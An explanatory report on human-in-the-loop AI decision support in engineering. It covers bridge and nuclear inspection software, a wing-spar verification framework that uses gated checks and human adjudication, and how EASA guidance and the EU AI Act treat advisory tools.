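# AI that advises and engineers who decide: human-in-the-loop design in engineering decision support

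## What it means for software to advise and an engineer to decide

Decision support is software that gives a person information or a recommendation but cannot carry it out. In engineering, this software now often contains an AI model trained on examples to mark a flaw in a photograph or draft a calculation. An engineer checks the output, and nothing is done to a bridge or reactor until the engineer decides. Organisations often call this arrangement "human in the loop".

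Michigan's transport department takes thousands of pictures during bridge inspections and stores most of them with little description. In *Enhance Bridge Image Attribution Through Automated Post Image Processing*, Attanayake, Battu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated for the department a set of models that Pang-jo Chun of the University of Tokyo had trained. The damage model was trained on more than 10,000 images to recognise 18 kinds of damage and deterioration. On one photograph of a Michigan bridge, it drew boxes round three cracks and gave each a confidence score between 0.73 and 0.80 out of 1.

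The software's score reflects how closely the pattern in the picture matches what the model has learned to treat as a crack, and it depends on the quality of the picture. It doesn't measure how deep the crack is or whether the girder can still carry its load. An engineer has to determine that, perhaps by going back to the bridge, and then decide whether to leave the crack alone, monitor it or order a repair.

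The engineer also has to consider that the output may be wrong. In November 2025, Attanayake and colleagues gave photographs to GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's current general-purpose model. For a picture of broken concrete, it wrote a fluent, report-ready paragraph that named the wrong bridge element and reported no clear cracking, although a crack was visible. For another picture, it listed light corrosion on a guardrail that had none; a shadow may have caused the error. The researchers concluded that a human in the loop remains essential for validating such outputs. Validation by an engineer here means that a qualified person judges a particular output to be both correct and fit for the decision at hand. For example, a model can mark the location of a real crack correctly without giving the engineer sufficient grounds to close a lane.

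### Approving, supervising and labelling

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each action before it happens. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), similarly describes an AI that suggests an action and a person who validates or corrects it before anyone or anything executes it. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts while a person watches and can stop it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes these people as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. An example is a controller that adjusts a chemical plant's valves while an operator watches. If the operator were called away for an hour, the controller would keep running, whereas a human-in-the-loop system would wait for approval.

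Decision support describes the software, and human in the loop describes the procedure around it, so the two overlap but are not the same. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) reports on a pilot at four UK planning authorities. The system finds names, addresses and other personal details in planning applications, which the authorities must publish, and an officer confirms each item before an editing tool removes it from the file. A human is in the loop there, but the software is connected to the editing tool, and the officer's click triggers the removal. A mistaken click changes a document at once, whereas in Michigan a mistaken reading of a box would still have to pass through a work order and a repair crew, and more people might notice it on the way.

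Much of the machine-learning literature uses "human in the loop" to mean people who help train a model. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) notes that the term often refers to interactive training, and distinguishes this from assisted decisions, where the person makes the final call. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the privacy association IAPP, find that the phrase is used for oversight of both training and a system in operation. Someone who draws boxes around cracks in training images slightly influences every later output but isn't responsible for any particular bridge, whereas an engineer who approves a finding is responsible for the bridge it concerns, and a mistake affects only that bridge. A company can therefore truthfully say it had humans in the loop even if they all finished their work before the first real inspection.

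Some researchers use "human-in-the-loop" in nearly the opposite sense. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that several systems called human-in-the-loop are misnamed, because the human is in control of them. They keep that term for systems in which the AI is in charge and people give it corrections, and prefer "AI-in-the-loop" for those in which the expert is in charge and the AI assists. Malmqvist and Barber follow this usage, calling their planning system AI-in-the-loop because it commits nothing without an officer's approval. They reserve "human-in-the-loop" for an AI that works alone and passes exceptions and doubtful cases to a person. By these definitions, the Michigan arrangement would be AI-in-the-loop, although its own report calls it human-in-the-loop. A buyer who reads "human in the loop" in a brochure should ask what happens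 to a case that no person has looked at, because a system that requires approval before action will not act on it, while one that only escalates exceptions and doubtful cases will let the AI's answer stand.

Natarajan and colleagues argue that if the expert leads, evaluators should judge the software mainly by how it affects the expert's results, rather than by the model's accuracy. The Michigan system labelled the parts of a bridge with 92.1% accuracy. That figure is useful, but it doesn't measure how often an inspector using the system reaches the right finding.

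### Four functions that software can take over separately

The terms "automated" and "manual" are too coarse to describe decision-support systems. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Systems in which software advises and an engineer decides have a recognisable pattern of automation across the four functions.

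| Function | In a bridge inspection | Under this design |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Taking and sorting photographs | Software may do it |
| Analysing it | Marking a possible crack, measuring its length | Software does it and an engineer checks |
| Choosing | Judging whether the crack needs repair | An engineer does it; software may at most recommend |
| Acting | Closing a lane, sending a crew | Software has no part in it |

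A tool still in development for several American states is meant to perform part of the first two functions. Caltrans' *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a research note from California's transport department, describes a headset for inspectors who look for fatigue cracks, which repeated traffic loads open in steel. A model will pick out regions that may be cracked in images from the headset, a tablet or a drone. A second, video-based method can then examine each region more closely, and the software will project the result as a hologram onto the steel in front of the inspector. The work runs until September 2027, with tests planned in a University of Kansas laboratory and on bridges in Kansas and other participating states. The stated purpose is "human-in-the-loop decision making", and under the plan the software only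 shows and records what it finds.

Designs tend to drift from advising to deciding in the row for choosing. A list of bridges in order of urgency is meant as a recommendation, but if the department has money for ten repairs and always takes the top ten, the ranking has become the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues warn in their abstract that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An inspector who now searches a girder unaided would, with the headset, spend at least part of the time judging marks, which is a different task that the same person may do better or worse.

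### Where the principle comes from

The rule that computers should support decisions and people should make them took shape in business schools in the 1970s. Scott Morton (1978), in *Some Perspectives on Computerized Management Decision Making Systems*, called the difference between decision making and decision support a key concept. He observed that computers already made some decisions, such as scheduling a refinery or approving credit, because someone could specify every step in advance. Other decisions were "semi-structured", meaning they were too ambiguous to leave entirely to a computer, but managers could make them better with help than by intuition alone. For these he wanted systems that would support managers, and the book he and Peter Keen published the same year made it a maxim that such systems should support managerial judgement, not replace it.

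He used chess as an example. No program of the time could seriously challenge a good player, so he proposed building an assistant instead of an opponent. It would draw on a store of great opening moves, take over the endgame by exhaustive search, and only point out obvious moves and pitfalls in the middle game.

The chess example has aged, because programs have been stronger than the best humans for decades. *Decision Support Systems*, a 1982 working paper by Ginzberg and Stohr, defined the field as covering situations where it is "not possible or not desirable" to automate the whole decision. These are separate reasons to keep a person involved. An organisation that keeps an engineer because the model misses cracks should reconsider once the model stops missing them, but that improvement is no cause to reconsider if the engineer is there because someone must be accountable for the bridge.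 Scott Morton relied mostly on the first kind of reason, arguing that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. That is an empirical claim, and it can be true for one task and false for another.

Scott Morton also saw an advantage for the builder. He wrote that a system that replaces people has to be complete, while a support system can leave things out because the manager is still there to override it. The reviewer must then notice whatever the system lacks.

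In 2026, Oklahoma's transport department stated the principle for engineering in almost the same words as older versions of it. The state has nearly 23,000 bridges, and a consultancy helped the department prepare 30 years of inspection data so that staff could put questions to an AI platform. Lance Underwood, who directs the department's enterprise systems, told IT Brew that AI has to be "decision support, not decision replacement". He added that no model should ever be the sole basis for a safety-critical conclusion and that "final safety decisions remain with qualified professionals". That last remark concerns who answers for the result. He also asked for confidence scores and continuous validation, which address the risk that a model might be wrong. TxDOT (2026), the Texas department, likewise wants AI-driven outcomes grounded in institutional context before anyone finalises or implements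 them.

### What the software leaves out

Software that cannot act can still settle an outcome by selecting what the engineer sees. The Michigan interface lets the user set a confidence threshold, below which the software draws no box. Whoever sets the threshold makes a decision about every photograph in the archive before seeing any of them. Attanayake and colleagues note that higher thresholds omit damage that is hard to detect because the image is unclear. In one of their pictures, of corroding steel bars in concrete, the scores ran from 0.26 to 0.92. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed the lowest-scoring finding without showing that anything had been removed.

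Records can be overlooked in the same way. If an Oklahoma engineer asks the platform which bridges have a certain problem, a bridge with a missing or wrongly coded entry will be left out of the answer, and no one will consider whether to repair it. Underwood told GovTech that the platform makes analysis quicker because staff no longer have to question which piece of data is accurate. This is a real gain for an office that used to hunt through scattered files, but staff probably also have fewer chances to stumble on a wrong figure.

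The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes. The paper calls it a flawed assumption that a decision is no longer automated once a human supervises the system. It asks for an operator with proper training and enough authority to override the system. But operators can override only the outputs they see. How much an omission matters therefore depends on whether the engineer sees only what the software flags, corrects a complete draft, or assesses the case separately and then compares the two assessments.

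### Words for errors

Suppose software checks 1,000 bridge photographs, 50 of which show a real crack. It flags 60 photographs, and 40 of those show a real crack. The *detection rate* is the share of real defects that the software finds, here 40 of 50, or 80%. A *false call* is a sound area reported as a defect, such as a shadow marked as corrosion, and here there are 20. *Precision* is the share of reported defects that are real, here 40 of 60, or about 67%.

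If a faultless engineer reviews only the 60 flagged photographs, the engineer rejects all 20 false calls and the precision of the final list rises to 100%. The detection rate stays at 80%, because the other 10 cracks are among the 940 photographs that nobody opened. With a lower threshold, the software might flag 200 photographs and catch 48 of the cracks. The detection rate would then be 96%, but the precision of its flags would fall to 24%, and the engineer would have more than three times as many photographs to review.

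Three more terms describe how engineers go wrong with an aid. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough, as when an inspector sees no box on a photograph and passes it after a glance. *Misuse* is accepting an aid's wrong output, as when an engineer signs off guardrail corrosion that was only a shadow. *Disuse* is rejecting an aid's right output, as when an inspector who has dismissed a dozen false calls that morning also dismisses the thirteenth mark, which is a real crack. Automation bias leads to misuse, and long runs of false calls tend to produce disuse, so a remedy for one can worsen the other. A warning to trust the software less should reduce the number of shadows recorded as corrosion, but it may also increase the number of real cracks that inspectors dismiss.

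## How an engineer checks an algorithm's output

Sandia National Laboratories makes ceramic components for American nuclear weapons. Its inspectors search finished parts under a microscope for hairline cracks, chips and voids. Inspecting one part takes up to an hour, and a new inspector needs one to two years of training. In 2026 Sandia began replacing the microscope with scanners, an AI model and a screen, but kept the inspectors. *Sandia turns to lightweight AI to speed up ceramic inspections* (Buntz, 2026) describes the new procedure in enough detail to trace a part through it.

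### One part, from scan to decision

An optical scanner records the surface of the part. An acoustic scanner sends sound through all of it, because light penetrates only a few microns into the ceramic. The software cuts each image into small patches, compares them with patterns it has learned from Sandia's data, and marks any patch that looks unusual. This takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per image. A mark means only that the patch differs from what the model has learned, so either a crack or a speck of dirt might produce one.

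The operator then opens a web app that shows the raw image next to a copy overlaid with the marks. The operator can zoom in and measure a marked feature, and then confirms the finding, overrides it or labels it, for example as a "crack". If neither the software nor the operator can identify the feature, the part leaves the line for manual examination or an engineering review.

The app sorts the results by anomaly score, most suspicious first. An inspector using a microscope could spend 45 minutes on a part before finding a defect on its last side. In the sorted list, the same defect should be near the top, so the operator can reject the part at once.

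Passing a part is harder than rejecting it, because an operator can reject a part after confirming one defect but needs more than one clean image to pass it. The operator must either continue to the end of the list or stop partway and trust the low scores. Jesse Adamczyk, the project's leader, says in Sandia National Laboratories' May 2026 release *AI's eyes to help with component inspections* that operators will catch any defect the AI misses. They can do so only if they keep studying unmarked images.

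Sandia wants to cut inspection time from an hour per part to minutes and raise the detection rate above 99%. Adamczyk's rough estimate for manual visual inspection, about 80%, is for industry in general and is not a measurement of Sandia's inspectors. When the release came out, staff were still installing the equipment and expected to have it running by early autumn.

### Who looks first, and at what

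Sandia's operators can see everything, but the software chooses the order. Other inspection systems divide the reading between software and engineer differently, and that division determines which mistakes the engineer can catch.

In a *filter arrangement*, the software screens the data first and the engineer sees only what it flags. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, described one in *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022). The steel lid of a pressurised-water reactor has dozens of openings for tubes, and analysts search ultrasonic recordings of each opening for cracks. In a field trial at an American plant, the recordings would have stretched 4.4 miles end to end, and the software flagged 463 feet of them, or about 2%.

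An analyst who reads those 463 feet can dismiss a false call. This takes skill, since more than half of the flags came from weld interfaces and mechanical effects that an expert has to tell apart from damage. But the analyst can't find a crack in the other 98%, which he or she doesn't read. EPRI's proposal for examining such systems therefore ends the examination before the human candidate has read anything if the software leaves even one flawed region unflagged. EPRI also mentions a variation in which the analyst reads a stretch on either side of each flag. That would help the analyst find a crack just outside a marked region, but not one farther along the tube.

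Engineers also need to interpret an algorithm's flags. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) graded a commercial system's output on welds containing known flaws. In one example the system produced six flags for two flaws, so a reviewer who counted flags would have reported the wrong number of flaws. Four of the flags lay on the same crack, and one had no size.

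In a *draft-and-review arrangement*, the software produces a complete analysis and the engineer corrects it. *Validating Multi-Model AI-Generated Acceptance Criteria in Requirements Engineering* (Abbasi, Ihantola and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for writing acceptance criteria, the conditions software must meet before its customer accepts it. Up to four language models draft criteria for the same request, and the drafts appear side by side. The reviewer selects, edits or regenerates them, and nothing is final until the reviewer submits it.

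Here the engineer reads the draft before forming their own answer. They can check a wrong number against its source, but to notice an omission they need a list of what the draft should contain, from a standard or from experience. Comparing the four drafts helps reveal a missing condition only if at least one of them includes it. The prototype can also display the example texts it gave the models. These come from other projects, so a criterion can agree with them and still be wrong for the current project, as Abbasi and colleagues acknowledge.

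In an *independent-reading arrangement*, the engineer and the software each analyse the raw data without seeing the other's result, and someone then compares the two. Nuclear plants have long used a similar method to inspect steam-generator tubes, whose walls are only a few millimetres thick and hold in the reactor's coolant. Analysts use electric currents to look for flaws in the walls. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes an exercise that imitated the field procedure with eleven teams, each made up of a primary analyst, a secondary analyst and a resolution analyst, who all reported independently.

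Nuclear plants used software for secondary inspections well before the current generation of AI. Zetec (2016), which sells inspection systems, cites an EPRI survey in which more than 95% of plants used automated analysis for this step. The practice was common enough that the NRC commissioned Argonne National Laboratory to study it.

When either the engineer or the software finds a crack that the other missed, their reports disagree and someone has to look again. In a filter arrangement, the engineer has no such chance to catch a crack that the software missed. A crack that both miss still goes undetected, and whoever settles a disagreement can side with the wrong report. Using two separate reports is also expensive, because a person has to read all the data. How the error rates compare depends largely on how often the engineer and the software miss the same flaw.

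A plant can combine the arrangements. In EPRI's trial, analysts used the filter while the plant's usual inspection contractor read the full data, and the two groups communicated only through the plant's staff. The contractor's report could therefore have revealed a missed flag.

The arrangement can also change during use. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) describes how Ringhals, a Swedish nuclear plant, used the software to screen the data first while analysts kept access to the full set. At first the analysts didn't trust it and reread everything. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and during the next outage the plant relied on it from the start. The analysts could still have opened the unflagged data, but the fewer of them did so, the closer the plant came to a filter arrangement.

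### What a real check consists of

An engineer can click "confirm" in a second, and a manager can't tell from the click whether anyone checked the output. To check it, the engineer needs the raw data. The algorithm that draws a box around a crack is the same one whose mistakes the engineer is looking for, so Sandia displays the unmarked image beside the marked one. For a structural calculation, the raw data are the inputs: the loads, supports, material and geometry.

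The engineer also needs a second way to reach the result, which may be much cruder than the first. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, reports an AI-assisted analysis of an aluminium wing spar, a 2.4-metre beam clamped at one end and loaded at the other. Ordinary beam theory, which an engineer can work through by hand, gives a stress of 171.3 megapascals (MPa) in the flange at the clamped end. The computer model's highest flange stress away from both ends was about 180 MPa. These stresses are at different places and needn't match, but confusing millimetres with metres would have made the numbers far apart.

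An even quicker test is to check that deflection grows in proportion to load, as it must in a linear model. Tan's model deflected 20.90 mm at the tip under the basic load and 31.35 mm, or 1.5 times as much, under 1.5 times that load. This checks the arithmetic, but not whether the basic load was right.

An engineer can also check the output against physical limits. The forces at the clamp have to balance the load on the tip, whatever software did the calculation. Tan's 12 linear stress analyses all passed this test. A thirteenth analysis, which allowed for large movements, had an imbalance of about 0.02% in the turning moment, twice the tolerance. Tan judged this consistent with a known simplification in how the model attached the load, which should produce an error of almost exactly this size. Tan still used the analysis only as a diagnostic, not to support releasing the result.

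To validate a result, an engineer must also judge whether it is fit for the decision, and software has offered less help with that. *A Work-Centered Approach for Cyber-Physical-Social System Design* (Cabour, Ledoux and Bassetto, 2021) examines how inspectors decide whether used aircraft-engine parts can go back into service. According to a review it cites, existing inspection systems helped inspectors search for flaws, and the more advanced ones also classified them, but none supported the decision about the part. The paper also cites an estimate that up to half of the knowledge inspectors use appears in no written procedure. If that is roughly right, a checklist can't cover everything an inspector needs to consider.

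The engineer should record the reason for each decision. Tan requires the record to include the name of an authorised person, what that person did, a list of the AI's contributions, and the reasoning and evidence behind the decision. If a crack has grown by the next inspection, the next engineer can see what to measure again from an entry such as "Accepted; second scan gives a depth of 0.3 mm against a limit of 0.5 mm", but would learn very little from "Accepted" alone.

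The engineer needs the *authority to reject* a result, because the earlier steps are pointless without it. At Sandia, the operator can overrule the software and has the final say. Engineers who need a manager's permission to reject results, but not to accept them, will probably reject fewer. Regulators and courts decide what the engineer's signature means in law.

Finally, the organisation has to state in advance what happens when the evidence is insufficient. Otherwise the engineer can only accept or reject, and an engineer who can't tell which is right may accept under deadline pressure. Sandia pulls the part from the line in such cases.

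### A different check for each piece of work

Tan, an engineer at Queen's University Belfast, published the wing-spar analysis in October 2026 to demonstrate a general framework. Its premise is that different parts of a project need different checks. Tan calls these parts "workflow units" and assigns each to one of the following regimes.

| Tan's regime | Who or what produces the result | What lets it through | Units in the wing-spar study |
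|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | A program that tests it against an approved specification | 1 |
| B | AI | A statistical test, calibrated on earlier cases | 0 |
| C, adjudicate | AI drafts it | An authorised person accepts it, perhaps after changes | 4 |
| C, assist | A person, with labelled advice from AI | The person's own recorded decision | 6 |
| D | An established program without AI | Evidence that the program works for this kind of input | 6 |
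| E | Usually a person, without AI | A record that no AI output contributed | 0 |

To place a unit, the engineer works through a series of questions. If an established program does the job and AI would add nothing worthwhile, the program stays. If AI can't contribute or isn't permitted to, the work goes ahead without it. If AI may contribute but its output may not become the finished product, it only advises. In the remaining cases, AI may produce the result. A testing program then checks the result if someone has already written one. Otherwise, a calibrated statistical test is used if available, and if not, a person checks the result.

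Before work starts, each unit gets a record of its requirement, its acceptance method, any fallback, and the evidence that the method's conditions hold. If any of that evidence is missing, the unit is "not ready" and people continue without AI.

The statistical test is the most demanding regime to set up. In the simplest case, to be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the outputs its test admits are wrong, an organisation would need 299 admitted outputs with trustworthy labels and no errors. For a limit of 0.1%, it would need 2,995. It would also have to recalibrate after any material change in the model or the kind of work. A firm that processes thousands of similar inspection records might manage this, but a one-off spar doesn't provide enough cases. Tan also warns against treating agreement between several AI models as a substitute, citing research on more than 350 language models that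 found their errors were substantially correlated.

Tan doesn't rank the regimes, because they guarantee different things. If regime A's testing program works, everything it admits meets the written specification. Regime C guarantees only that an authorised person, who may be wrong, made the decision and that the record identifies AI's part in it.

### The wing spar

Tan divided the spar analysis into 17 units, fixed the rules and tools in advance, and ran the process once. The only AI output that went straight into the calculation was a computer-aided design (CAD) program, a script that builds the spar's geometry. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it in about 40 seconds, in a fresh session with no access to the reference design or the code that would test the script.

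That code, which Tan calls a gate, ran the CAD script, reloaded the resulting geometry in a separate process and measured it. Among other things, it checked for six flat faces, four holes with a radius of 60 mm, three stiffeners in the right places and the correct areas. Positions had to be right to a thousandth of a millimetre. The script passed all 23 checks at the first attempt, and Tan used it unchanged. If it had failed, the model would have had two more attempts. If those had failed too, an engineer's own script would have had to pass the same gate, and the work would have stopped if it did not.

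The result depends on the gate's reliability, so Tan had tested the gate beforehand on 15 deliberately damaged versions of the reference design. One had a hole 1 mm out of place, another had a hole with a radius of 59 mm, and a third printed the correct overall dimensions although one of its holes had moved. The gate rejected all 15. This is good evidence but not proof that the gate works, since it might miss a kind of damage that Tan had not tested. The gate also could not check whether the geometry suited the analysis. Tan judged that separately and accepted the geometry with limitations.

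Established programs without AI then did the calculation using the finite-element method, which divides the spar into thousands of small pieces and works out the stress in each. As the pieces shrink, the calculated stress should *converge*, or settle towards a fixed value. If it keeps changing, it still depends partly on the size of the pieces. Before seeing any results, Tan therefore decided to accept a stress only if it changed by no more than 5% between the medium mesh, with 12,152 pieces, and the fine mesh, with 47,046.

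The highest stress that the rule compared with the limit was 246.5 MPa, in the flange, well below the material's allowable yield stress of 469 MPa. But the figure on the medium mesh was 182.6 MPa, a difference of 25.9% of the finer-mesh value, so the stress had not converged. The stress in the stiffeners changed by 16.4% and also failed the rule, while the stress in the web, the spar's vertical plate, changed by 3.5% and met it. The evaluation program did not pass any of the four stress criteria and referred them to Tan for judgement. It passed the two buckling criteria. The lower buckling result was 4.8 times the applied load, against a required 1.5, and both results had barely changed between meshes.

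Refusing to pass the part was reasonable even at roughly half its allowable stress, because after a jump that large between two meshes, nobody can tell what a third would give. Tan had expected an unreliable peak at the clamped end and had excluded that region from the measure. The highest remaining stress was at the other end, in a corner where the model applies the load. Beam theory gives no bending moment at the free end of such a beam, so a large stress there probably comes more from how the model attaches the load than from the bending of the spar.

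After recording the verdicts, Tan excluded both ends of the flange and found that the stress in the rest had changed by only about 0.2%. Tan could have passed the flange by adopting this measure, but kept the existing rule, recorded the gap as a limitation and left any better rule for a new version and a new run. The stiffeners would have failed under either measure, because their stress still changed by about 13% when Tan excluded the areas next to the flanges.

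All of this comes from one author and one run. Tan approved the rules, reviewed the gate's code and made every engineering judgement, so no independent engineer tested the framework. One success is little evidence of how often AI-written CAD would pass. Tan doesn't claim that the spar is safe, that it would meet certification rules or that the procedure saves time. The study does show that an engineer can carry out such a procedure from start to finish, and it includes a case in which rules set in advance held back a favourable number.

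### Should a person review everything?

A cautious organisation may prefer a simpler rule that a qualified person reviews every AI output. Tan calls this conservative but incomplete, and the spar supports that view. A reviewer looking at a drawing of a 2.4-metre spar could easily overlook a hole that is 1 mm out of place, whereas the gate measures every hole the same way every time. A reviewer might also have approved a stress at half the allowable value, particularly late in a project.

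Tan also objects that blanket review doesn't by itself leave a record of what anyone checked, or against which specification. For example, before the controlled run, Tan audited the records of Tan's own April 2026 version of the same analysis and found 22 items to classify, none of which had the evidence the framework requires. The old record presented some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence indicated that they were human judgements nobody had written down. The audit didn't show that the old results were wrong. The original solver run balanced its forces almost perfectly, but the record cited no evidence validating the solver for that kind of problem.

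The spar example also supports wider human review. The stress rule excluded the clamped end but should also have excluded the loaded end. A person had approved the rule, and the evaluation program applied it as written. The convergence test happened to catch the problem. If the stress at the loaded end had settled on a misleading value, the program could have passed or failed the flange on the wrong number, and only someone who checked the location of the peak would have noticed. Tan describes a related danger. If reviewers examine only what the automatic tests leave out, nobody examines a requirement that both the tests and the reviewers' instructions have missed.

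Ten of the spar's 17 units ended in a person's decision, so the spar example doesn't support removing people. The other seven relied on the gate or on established programs, and no engineer repeated their calculations by hand. The more defensible rule is that a person should review whatever can't be reduced to a reliable test, as well as the tests themselves and what they leave out. At Sandia, no written specification would let a program decide whether a faint mark in a ceramic is a void or a harmless variation, so the operator decides.

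### From an override to a new version

When a Sandia operator overrides a mark, the decision applies to that part. Sandia collects the labels that operators add and can build future training data from them. The prototype by Abbasi and colleagues keeps a fuller record. It logs the models and settings, each model's output, the reviewer's selections and edits, and the final submission, and it stores the human decisions separately from the models' output. Someone can later use this record to count how often reviewers changed a given model's drafts.

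A log of engineers' overrides isn't ready to train on. Some overrides are mistakes. If engineers review only the data that the software flags, the log also contains the false calls they dismissed but hardly any of the cracks the software missed, because nobody looked at the unflagged data. A model retrained on that log alone could learn to flag too little and miss more cracks as a result.

EPRI's trial included a safeguard against this. On data from the plant's previous outage, the software kept flagging a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on site with three files from that outage, which reduced the flagged share from about 5% to 2%. Before using the new version on current data, they ran it on benchmark data to check it still detected flaws as well as before. They could do this in the middle of an outage because the trial ran alongside the official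 inspection and didn't count towards it.

When an inspection does count, the plant can't retrain the model so freely. Under EPRI's proposal, the developer freezes the model before the qualification examination, and any later change invalidates the result. The model at Ringhals is frozen too. An improvement based on overrides therefore has to wait for a new version, which must pass its own tests and be approved before anyone relies on it. Tan applies the same rule to the checks. Changing an approved specification creates a new version, and engineers must re-evaluate every gate that depends on it.

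With a frozen model, an analyst may have to dismiss the same harmless weld feature at every outage until the next version arrives. But the model also gives the same output for the same data. If someone finds a crack years later, an investigator can run the old recordings through the approved version and find out whether the software failed to flag the crack or the analyst dismissed the flag.

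## What regulators and professional bodies require

Few engineering tools have to pass an examination as specific as the one for nuclear inspection software. General AI law or the rules of an industry such as aviation may apply to the rest. In the United States, a licensed engineer often has to sign the result, regardless of the software used. These rules differ on how much it matters that the software only advises. European aviation guidance separates systems that can act from those that can't, while the EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly according to their purpose.

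### Sorting systems by their power to act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how authority is split between system and user. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other's approval. Its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) sorts AI systems into six sublevels, starting from the four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues.

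| Level | What the system does | User's authority | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Organising incoming information |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A, cooperation | Decides and acts; the user can override everything | Full | Automatic landing, with the pilot free to go around |
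| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts with some independence | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Acts; the user steps in after an alert | Limited | One operator watching a fleet of drones |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Acts with no user involved | Not applicable | None |

Decision support belongs in Level 1. A program that draws a box around a crack would be 1A, and one that recommends a repair would be 1B. Moving to Level 2 roughly corresponds to moving from human in the loop to human on the loop, because a Level 2A system can act while the user watches.

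The boundary between EASA's Levels 1 and 2A is unclear for some automatic actions. EASA puts a system in 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action the user has chosen, but a note to the same scheme allows some automatic action at Level 1. The British planning software that removes personal details after an officer clicks could fit either level. If the level is in doubt, the applicant has to assume the higher one.

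A system's level depends on the most it can do and stays the same throughout its use, so a firm can't bring a Level 2 system down to Level 1 by promising that staff will treat its output as advice. The scheme is less help when a department gradually comes to treat advice as the decision. Software whose ranking the department always follows is still only recommending, so its level doesn't change.

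The level and the system's criticality help determine which of EASA's objectives a developer must meet. These objectives are guidance for now. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to respond to comments on them. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

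ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, makes a similar distinction for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure rises too far. At usage level A1, the AI is part of the safety system and can make automated decisions about its function, so it could trigger the shutdown. At A2, the AI is also part of the system but can't make those decisions. It might only look for failing sensors. B1 and B2 differ in the same way, but they apply to AI that developers use while building the system. Level C is for AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and level D is for AI that designers have separated well enough to have no effect on it.

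Software that advises an operator on reactor settings would probably be level C, since bad advice could make shutdowns necessary more often. The crack-marking program is harder to classify because it isn't connected to an electronic safety system. The report is guidance and sets no requirements of its own.

### Does an advisory tool escape the EU's high-risk class?

The AI Act has no separate tier for software that advises. It places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. According to European Commission guidance, a system can be high-risk either because it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, or because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III.

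The Annex III entry that matters most to engineers concerns critical infrastructure. It covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and buildings aren't on the list, although rail equipment may be covered through the product route. A tool for inspecting a power station could fall under electricity supply. A tool for inspecting a road bridge is more doubtful, because the entry mentions road traffic but not the structures that carry it.

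Much then depends on what counts as a "safety component". The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure endangers them. The regulation's preamble excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety.

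A supplier that calls its crack detector "user assistance" has a weak argument if customers buy the detector to prevent a collapse. The definition also covers failure, so the working arrangement matters. A missed crack is less dangerous in an independent-reading arrangement than in a filter arrangement, so the supplier has a better case when the reading is independent.

A system that does fall under Annex III can still leave the high-risk class through Article 6(3), which exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm. The supplier must show that at least one of four conditions holds:

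- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, and isn't meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper review.
- It performs a task that is preparatory to an assessment.

These conditions do not include a person making the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state explicitly that human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so by itself it doesn't affect the system's classification. A supplier can't obtain the exemption just by requiring somebody to check the output. How people use the system counts only as evidence about the task, for example that the software's part is preparatory.

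For an inspection tool that otherwise falls within Annex III, the conditions would probably exempt some functions and not others, even when they look much alike to a user. Sorting photographs by location and date seems preparatory. Checking an inspector's finished report for errors could count as improving a completed activity. Marking cracks for an engineer to assess is harder to exempt, because the marks shape the assessment. The Commission also treats linked modules as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision, so a supplier can't exempt such a system by selling the sorting and the marking as separate programs.

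Being advisory doesn't exempt a tool from the EU AI Act's high-risk class. Many engineering tools will still fall outside that class because they aren't safety components in one of the listed uses. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure entry a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's (2026) guidelines were a draft in May 2026, and their part on general principles states that they aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

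### What Article 14 requires, and when

For systems inside the class, Article 14 makes human oversight a design requirement. The supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
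- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

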